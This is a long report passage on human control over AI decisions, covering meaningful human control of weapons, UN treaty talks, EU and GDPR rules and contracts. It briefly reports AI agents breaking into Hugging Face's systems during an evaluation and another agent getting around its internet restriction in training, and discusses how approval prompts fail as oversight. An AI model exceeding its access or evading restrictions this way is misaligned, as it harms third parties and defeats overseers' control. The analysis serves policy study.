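The gain from not waiting for a human separates these cases best. People handed over the three decisions where that gain is greatest and largely kept the other three. The visibility of mistakes doesn't have a consistent effect. Programmers trust an agent more because they can run its code and see whether it works, but airlines are more cautious because a crash is obvious to everyone. Whether someone can repair a mistake may matter more. In the February study, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions to be irreversible.

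Six cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations, though, and someone who chose six others might find a different pattern. Even among these six, military targeting fits the pattern poorly, because the people harmed by a mistake are often on the other side.

The cases also can't show how often people hand decisions over. We included these three handovers and three refusals because they are well known or well documented, so they don't imply a rate of 50 per cent. Suppose 1,000 organisations consider letting AI make some decision, and 50 of them do. If 40 per cent of the handovers make the news but only 1 per cent of the refusals do, a newspaper reader will hear of 20 handovers and about 10 refusals, and will conclude that two-thirds of organisations hand over, when the true figure is one in 20. Reported cases can also lead readers to underestimate the rate, because people who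 hand decisions over by habit don't announce it and may not notice they have done it.

### Can people take a decision back?

Several of these handovers would worry people less if they were easy to undo. One test came in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and on 28 August the company restarted its largest planned run.

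On 20 September another agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then said it would pause training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. A model without tools can still answer questions, so removing the tools turns an agent back into an advisory system.

These pauses show that an owner can withdraw autonomy it has granted, at least for a while. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI lost control over what its agents did but kept control at a higher level, over whether to run them. It was well placed to pause them because it owned the computers and still employed people who could do the work. It also had strong reasons to resume. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has argued that one laboratory pausing alone would mainly change which company leads.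 The first pause was temporary, and OpenAI imposed it only after a break-in at another company.

Aviation regulators have forced a more lasting reversal. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing's revised software still acts by itself, but it compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

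Taking a decision back gets harder as the people who used to make it leave or forget how. If a hospital let software read all its chest scans and lost a fifth of its qualified readers every year, only about half would remain after three years. A Claude Code user can return to manual approval with a couple of keystrokes. But testers who had seen 50 or more approval prompts approved about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, so the user would also have to start reading the prompts again.

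## What would meaningful human control require?

Every tester who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment would have satisfied a rule that requires only human approval. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had noticed the weakness of such rules by 2013, when they began to demand "meaningful" human control.

### Where the phrase comes from

The British government told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, doubted that the promise meant much. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence document describing a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on its own sensor data, and that this would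 be legal if the system properly applied the laws of war.

The promise and the document are compatible if "control" is loose enough. Somebody always sets a few limits on a mission, such as the area and the type of target, and a minister could call that human control. Article 36 thought it was clearly not enough, and listed three requirements for each attack:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system suggested this object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
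- **Action.** A person does something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

An approval click alone meets only the requirement of action. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) illustrate this in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* with a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires every shot, but a wire connecting the bulb's circuit to the weapon could do the same job. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of Parliament that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

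Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". One attack could hit several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a system carried out several attacks that each needed a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. Others soon dropped the phrase "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that speakers might mean control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The difference matters for missile defence, where a crew controls the weapon by switching it on but doesn't choose each shot.

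### How much does she have to know?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that hardly any weapon in history would meet it. Soldiers have attacked without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and they have never been able to call back a rock after throwing it.

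They looked instead at how people control weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and found three common components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained to use it, so that they can control it effectively.

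Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum time for meaningful human control. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see, with only sensors and computers to inform her. They count this as meaningful control because she judges the readings in light of what else she knows. But the pilot has trained for one narrow question, whether an aircraft is hostile, and an officer who gets a proposal about an unfamiliar street has much less to draw on.

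A drawback of taking the standard from accepted weapons is that it will tend to approve whatever armed forces already do. CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published the paper, also told diplomats that describing the components of meaningful human control doesn't settle whether states should adopt the concept.

People who use the term "meaningful human control" disagree about whether it adds anything to existing law. If it is only a means of obeying the laws of war, an autonomous weapon that obeyed them perfectly would need no further human control, but if it is a separate requirement, that weapon could still be illegal. Article 36 argued for keeping a person involved however good the machine became, because the law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and no formula determines how much harm is acceptable. Somebody therefore has to make a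 moral judgement and be free to get it wrong. Opponents can reply that the civilians would care more about whether the judgement was right than about who made it.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in danger outside but can't make himself leave the house isn't responding to a reason he accepts. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the brainwasher's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the software, the weapon and the staff as parts of one such process, and derive two conditions for meaningful control.

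**Tracking** requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. To check this, we have to ask what would have happened in different circumstances. If children had been at the site, would the system have detected them? If their presence had given the commander a reason to hold fire, would the strike have stopped?

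A system can have a good record while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well as long as the wolves were in snow and the huskies weren't. A program that recognised rocket launchers by the bare ground around them might do well in a desert, then mistake a lorry on a building site for a launcher.

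**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She may have acted long before they occur. A drunk driver, for example, can't control the car properly at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

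The same person has to be able to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person in this example has all the understanding that tracing requires, even though the group does. Officials' accounts of the Minab school strike describe something similar, since some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and Palantir said this wasn't its responsibility.

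A system can meet both conditions and still cause terrible harm. If a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the attack is under meaningful human control on this account, which is why she is guilty of it.

### One officer, two mornings

On Monday, the officer has an hour to consider a strike on a launcher. She watches the raw video, reads the intercepted signals, checks the map for houses and asks for another pass by the drone. In training she learned that the software sometimes mistakes timber lorries for launchers. If the target had been a lorry, or had stood next to a clinic, she would probably have refused, so the strike tracks the relevant reasons. It also traces to her, because she knows the software's weaknesses and that she will have to answer for any deaths.

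On Tuesday, she has 40 proposals and about 20 seconds for each. The screen shows a location, a countdown and a confidence score of 91 out of 100. If the object were a lorry, the score might still be 91 and she would still approve. She knows people will blame her for a mistake, but she can't tell what the score is based on.

Tuesday's strikes could still meet the tracking condition, because the reasons needn't be the operator's. If the software reliably withheld a proposal whenever civilians were nearby, the system would respond to reasons that its designers and the army's lawyers had supplied, and the officer would contribute nothing. Tracing would then have to lead to somebody else, perhaps a general who approved the use of every proposal scoring above 90, knew how often such proposals were wrong and accepted responsibility for the errors. If he had read only the vendor's brochure, and nobody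 else both understood the system and took responsibility for it, the strikes would not be under meaningful human control, however many officers approved them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. An army could test this by disconnecting the launcher and planting false proposals among the real ones. If an officer refused all 30 planted proposals, that would be fairly strong evidence, since someone who misses one in ten would refuse all 30 only 4 per cent of the time. But the test would cover only the kinds of mistake its designers had thought of. The theory also leaves open how reliable a system must be, so an army could not use it to set a pass mark.

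### Three official standards

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the location, duration, circumstances and scale of use. Its 2021 position also called for humans to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

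The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon. The US government has said that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the 2012 edition backed the phrase with practical requirements, including realistic tests against an adaptive adversary, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, clear ways to switch functions on and off, and training.

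In Geneva, government experts have been drafting elements of a possible agreement under a UN weapons convention. Their group is called the GGE on LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It lists measures that states *should* take:

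- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The draft's firmer prohibitions cover weapons that can't be used within the laws of war, and any use whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

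The verdicts in this table are interpretations, because none of the three standards mentions these exact cases:

| Use | ICRC | Pentagon directive | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Allowed within limits | Allowed | Allowed within limits |
| A drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert for an hour | Allowed within limits | Needs senior review | Allowed within limits |
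| A drone that hunts soldiers | Forbidden | Possible after senior review | Not clearly forbidden |
| A weapon that learns new target types during a mission | Forbidden if unpredictable | Possible if it passes tests and review | Discouraged, and forbidden if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects |
| An officer who approves software's targets in 20 seconds | Not covered | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Not covered |

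The sharpest disagreement is over the drone that hunts soldiers. The Geneva draft says autonomous weapons "should" be used only against "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out the drone because soldiers are people, not objects, but the word "should" makes it a recommendation.

Earlier versions of the draft were stricter about control itself. The November 2024 version prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later the draft still required human control, but Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the text no longer made clear that a lack of control was grounds for a ban. It also objected to the removal of a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable,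 reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them. Without explanations, those people would find it harder to meet the tracing condition.

By September 2026, delegates were discussing the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words. Otherwise, a government could argue that one program supervising another counts as control. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control. In November, governments agreed to spend two more years developing the text, so none of this wording is binding yet.

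### Is the phrase too vague?

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the phrase "meaningful human control" had won wide support partly because it was vague, and that its vagueness needed limits. She proposed the existing laws of war as a minimum standard, so that nobody could use the phrase to excuse an attack that was already illegal. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, similarly find international agreement only on the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. What makes control meaningful remains a "placeholder" that they try to fill.

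Defenders can reply that law depends on vague words. Judges have spent centuries working out what "reasonable care" means, one case at a time. But they can only do this when cases reach them, and courts seldom see how an army chose a target. If no court applies a vague standard, it may mean whatever each government wants. Russia already argues that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, according to the UN's automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

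A more precise rule is possible. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, for instance, recommends judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. But people can meet a precise rule without serving its purpose. If every approval has to take at least 60 seconds, an officer can wait out the time without considering the decision. It is probably better to combine measurable limits with a general duty, so that meeting the limits doesn't release an army from the duty.

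### Control in the planning room

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how NATO forces choose targets, argues that the debate focuses too much on the last person to act. In a planned air strike, intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders may have chosen the building, the weapon and the time of day before the pilot takes off. The pilot may see the target only on a screen. Even if she has little control over whom the bomb kills, the people who planned the strike may have some.

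An earlier version of this argument, by Mark Roorda, holds that an autonomous weapon can stay under sufficient control if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure before they launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller needn't be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. The commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how easily an enemy could hack it, whether her staff could switch it off and how well they are trained. A regulation that requires her to consider all this can't ensure that she is able to. She may also feel less responsible for an attack when a computer has made more of the decisions.

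Plans also go out of date. At a hypothetical rate of 5 per cent a year, 30 per cent of the sites on a target list will have changed their use after seven years. The school in Minab was on an outdated list. Earlier control can replace a late check only if the facts are unlikely to change in between, or if the weapon can recognise the changes that matter. Earlier control is better suited to a warship at sea than to a building in a city.

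Designers can sometimes help by choosing simpler surroundings for a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. The military equivalent would be to restrict a weapon that can't recognise civilians to areas where there are none.

### The person who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it.

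In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone, but accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the risk that they would stop paying attention. Research on automation bias had made that risk easy to foresee.

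The officer is in a similar position on Tuesday. If her army adds "the approving officer is accountable" to her job description but still gives her only a score and 20 seconds to decide, it meets Article 36's requirements for action and accountability but not for information. She can be court-martialled for mistakes she can't prevent. Her commander may also have less reason to improve the software, since she will take the blame.

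This is a strong objection to nominal control, which meaningful control was supposed to rule out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it is unfair to blame people who lacked the relevant control, and that criminal courts may refuse to convict them. They add that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, so it is more than a way of finding a culprit afterwards. They also give operators a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible. An officer can't easily refuse a posting because the screen is bad, so most of the responsibility for Tuesday should fall on whoever set the pace and bought the software.

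This might not happen in practice, because the officer's name is on the form, and the general's reasons for choosing a threshold of 90 may be classified or unrecorded.

### How a rule can miss the officer

The GGE on LAWS draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. It does not cover decision-support systems that need an officer's approval, because the approval counts as intervention even if it takes only a second. The draft also calls for measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons, so they would not apply to an officer who follows targeting software, even though the bias may matter most when a person is supposed to be checking.

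An earlier draft, from July 2024, dealt with this by extending the definition to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) supported the wording because it would close a loophole. The wording was gone by December 2025, so an army could keep the light-bulb arrangement outside the definition by having a person press the button.

In September 2026, the chair of the talks explained that the definition then under discussion depended on what a system is *capable* of doing, according to the UN transcript. That may cover a weapon with an approval button that its owner can disable. It wouldn't cover a weapon that can't fire without the button, or targeting software that passes its proposals to a separate missile crew. The chair also distinguished between a category of targets, within which the machine chooses, and a specific group that the attacking personnel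 "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation they had identified. His explanation didn't settle whether an officer has determined a target herself when software picked it and she had 20 seconds to agree, which is the question of effective authority.

Negotiators have reasonable grounds for leaving decision support out of a treaty. Nearly every modern attack relies on software, if only to draw a map or clean up a radar signal, and covering all of it might make the treaty unworkable. The ordinary laws of war still apply to the officer, who must take feasible precautions to check that her target is military.

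But the omission excludes much of the military AI that has caused the most public concern. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in Iran and Gaza, and the best-known systems there, Maven and Lavender, propose targets to people. A rule could cover these systems without covering every map if it regulated the approval of strikes instead of the weapon. It might, for example, require that whoever approves a strike recommended by software sees the underlying evidence as well as the score, and that the army records what that person saw and for how long.

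## Can treaties, laws and contracts keep decisions with people?

A rule requiring people to approve military strikes would need someone to adopt it, someone to check that armies follow it, and a penalty for those that don't. Governments could write the rule into a treaty, a parliament or ministry could impose it on its own country's army, or an AI company could include it in its software contracts.

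### One objection is enough

Governments have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if none of them objects. A government can let a text through without liking it, but it can also threaten to object until the others weaken it. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on coverage in The Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (Its parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

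At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings in 2022. In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

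The next review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Instead, governments gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, so it may never be legally binding. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, A News reported.

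Governments had already agreed in 2021 to "elaborate" "possible measures". The plan is now to elaborate an instrument, which is some progress, though not much for five years.

The November decision gives armies no new duties. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, because CCW parties accept each protocol separately. The convention has no inspectors or court of its own. A state that broke a protocol would mainly face protests from other governments and any sanctions they were willing to impose.

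### Who wants a treaty?

Speaking for 42 countries, Brazil told the experts' meeting in September 2025 that the draft was already good enough as a basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted more than 70 countries that agreed.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war put duties on states and people, not on machines, so it may be unclear who is responsible when a weapon picks the wrong target. According to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. They have a point, since the law already forbids commanders to attack civilians with any weapon. But it contains no explicit rule that a person must make the decision to attack, and many of the treaty's supporters want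 to add one.

The UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, can pass resolutions by majority vote, so a few opponents can't stop them there:

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2024 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2023, Russia and India were among the five states that opposed the resolution, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), but the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. By December 2025, under a new president, the United States had joined Russia and Israel in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More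 Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained both times. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument.

These majorities are large, but the world is further from a ban than they suggest. The 2025 resolution only called on CCW parties to work towards completing the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", which a government could support without promising to accept a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty at the November conference, A News reported. Each state also has one vote, regardless of how many drones it builds.

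Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules in November. Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation had deliberately stalled, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. It also reports that the United States had proposed spending five years on agreeing a negotiating mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

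Several other countries that develop AI weapons, including South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany, also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were ready to. A country can support a protocol in public with little risk if it expects another country to block it, so the consensus rule also makes it harder to tell which governments mean what they say.

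RBC-Ukraine reported in September that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the experts' draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. If the report is accurate, they removed the kind of provision that might have applied to an officer using a decision-support system.

### Going around the consensus

Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A news article notes that Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as a forum. No single state could then block the text, so it could be much stricter, but states that objected could stay out.

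Governments negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly in 2017. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, but no country with nuclear weapons had joined. Supporters of such treaties hope that a ban will make a weapon shameful even for states that haven't joined, and that banks will stop lending to the weapon's manufacturers. This approach probably works best for weapons that armies can do without.

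States can also leave a treaty they have joined. Some European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they feel threatened by Russia. Withdrawing allows them to have mines again without breaking the treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure if its members thought an enemy was gaining an advantage from using such weapons.

### What an inspector can see

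If governments agreed that a person must approve every strike, they would still need a way to check whether their rivals were complying. Inspectors can't verify that a person made a decision the way they can count missiles.

Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checked compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave off different patterns of neutrons, so experts built a detector that let inspectors tell them apart without opening them.

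This worked because the difference was physical. A warhead emits neutrons whatever its owner claims, both sides could check how the detector worked, and replacing a missile takes time. Whether a drone strike requires human approval may depend on a few lines of code, and an army could load a different version onto a thousand drones the day after an inspector read them. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody has a comparable method for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute by examining their internal parts, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

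An inspector who read every line of a drone's code could confirm that the drone waits for an officer's approval, but could not learn from the code how the officer decides whether to give it. The officer might study the video or only glance at a score, and nothing physical would show the inspector which.

Records could help with part of this. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a secure record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. An army could withhold the record from its rivals at first and give an international body a hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different code. If a school was hit, investigators could later ask for the record and check that it still matched the code.

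Inspectors could use such a system to catch crude cheating fairly reliably by sampling records. If an army left people out of the decision in 5 per cent of its strikes, and the records showed it, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. But a matching code proves only that nobody changed the record after submitting the code. An army could submit a false record from the start, or leave a strike out altogether. It could also follow the rule at almost no cost by paying a clerk to approve everything. To catch that, inspectors would need to know how long the clerk looked at each proposal, or plant false proposals, which few armies would allow.

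Fujimoto and Benz also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because private companies lead its development, it needs less physical infrastructure, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the meantime, governments could try "confidence-building measures", such as telling each other how they test their systems. These measures could reduce the fear that a rival has already stopped requiring human approval, though they don't limit any weapon.

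A treaty can work without inspectors. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies seem to have largely kept to it. But they lost little by complying, and they would probably lose more by keeping people in every targeting decision.

### Rules a government makes for itself

National and European law can avoid some of these problems, because officials can demand documents and courts can hear complaints. Three rules that require human involvement in different ways are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

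| Rule | Who has to follow it | What officials or courts check | Cost of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Design, testing and legality of certain weapons before development and again before fielding | Internal discipline |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of "high-risk" AI | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
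| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that let software decide about individuals | Whether software alone made the decision, often after a complaint | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

The directive is the only one of the three that applies to weapons, and it is the easiest to change because it is the department's own policy rather than a statute. The same officials write it, apply it and can waive its reviews in an emergency, and a civilian whose house was hit can't sue to enforce it. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and to report annually through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. These requirements let members of Congress object, but they don't prohibit anything.

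The reviews in the table come from the 2023 edition. In June 2026 the president ordered an update, due by 3 September, that could strengthen or remove these reviews without a vote in Congress.

The EU's AI Act is an ordinary law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can only change together. Article 14 covers AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as systems for ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers or helping the police. The provider has to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also let that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Employers and others who use these systems have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

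For some face-recognition systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This goes further than most rules because it requires people to check each result. The second person may not prevent mistakes, though, since adding a second crew member in Skitka's experiments didn't reduce either kind of error.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what people are *able* to do. A bank could install a clear screen with a working override button and train its clerk, and the clerk could still approve everything the software suggests. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance before sale, though authorities can investigate later.

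The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force and an army buy the same image-recognition program, only the police will have to provide for human oversight under the Act.

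### When a score is the decision

An organisation can try to avoid rules on automated decisions by keeping a person at the last step. The EU's highest court addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency.

A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score for her. She asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to delete data she thought was wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

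Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards. If the German credit agency SCHUFA was right that it decided nothing, Article 22 didn't apply to it. It might not have applied to the bank that used SCHUFA's score either, because a person there could have made the final decision. The bank also couldn't have explained the score, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

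The court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges looked at what this report calls effective authority, not only at formal authority. If the same reasoning applied to an officer who approves whatever scores above 90, the software's score would count as the decision. But the GDPR doesn't cover national security, so European courts are unlikely to apply it to a strike.

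The judges didn't say how heavily a company has to rely on a score. A better test than a bank's refusal rate is whether its clerks notice when a score is poor for an obviously bad reason, such as a debt that belonged to someone with the same name. The refusal rate can't settle the question, and neither can an officer's approval rate.

When an organisation relies on one of the main exceptions to Article 22, the applicant has at least the right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. But if the person who intervenes also trusts the score, the applicant may get the same answer.

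### Forty-one oversight policies

The researcher Ben Green examined this difficulty in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from different countries, including laws, proposals and official guidance, that called for human oversight when governments use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by software alone. Others required that a person be free to override the software, or asked for "meaningful" human involvement, for example by someone trained to understand the system.

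Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, even when the advice is explained to them. He also argued that such policies can do harm. An agency that couldn't justify letting a faulty program decide who gets bail might adopt it anyway by pointing to the judge who reviews its output. If the program fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge.

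He proposed replacing human oversight with what he called institutional oversight, in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if they approved.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, much as Europe's aviation regulator did when manufacturers wanted one pilot to fly alone during the cruise. An army that wanted its officers to approve software's proposals in 20 seconds would first have to test whether they catch bad proposals in that time. If they caught only 14 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the army couldn't count their approval as a safeguard. It might still be allowed to use the software, but it would have to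 defend it as a system that more or less decides by itself.

Green's proposal has weaknesses too. Officials under pressure to approve a system can sign off a weak report as easily as an officer can sign off a target backed by weak evidence, and an army can't publish how its targeting software fails without helping its enemies. A parliamentary committee could review the evidence in secret, but its members would have to rely on the army to tell them what they needed to know. Trial results may also become out of date once staff get used to the software, so the agency would have to repeat the tests.

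Still, it is easier to check whether an army has followed the proposal than whether its officers have paid attention. A committee can read a test report before the army uses the system, but it can't watch thousands of officers read their screens.

### "All lawful uses"

A company that supplies AI to a government can try to set limits by contract that the government won't put into law. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. The two signed a $200 million contract that July. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and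 lethal autonomous warfare.

US law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the main limits specific to them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The demand for "all lawful uses" would therefore have let the Pentagon, as the customer, largely decide for itself what it could do.

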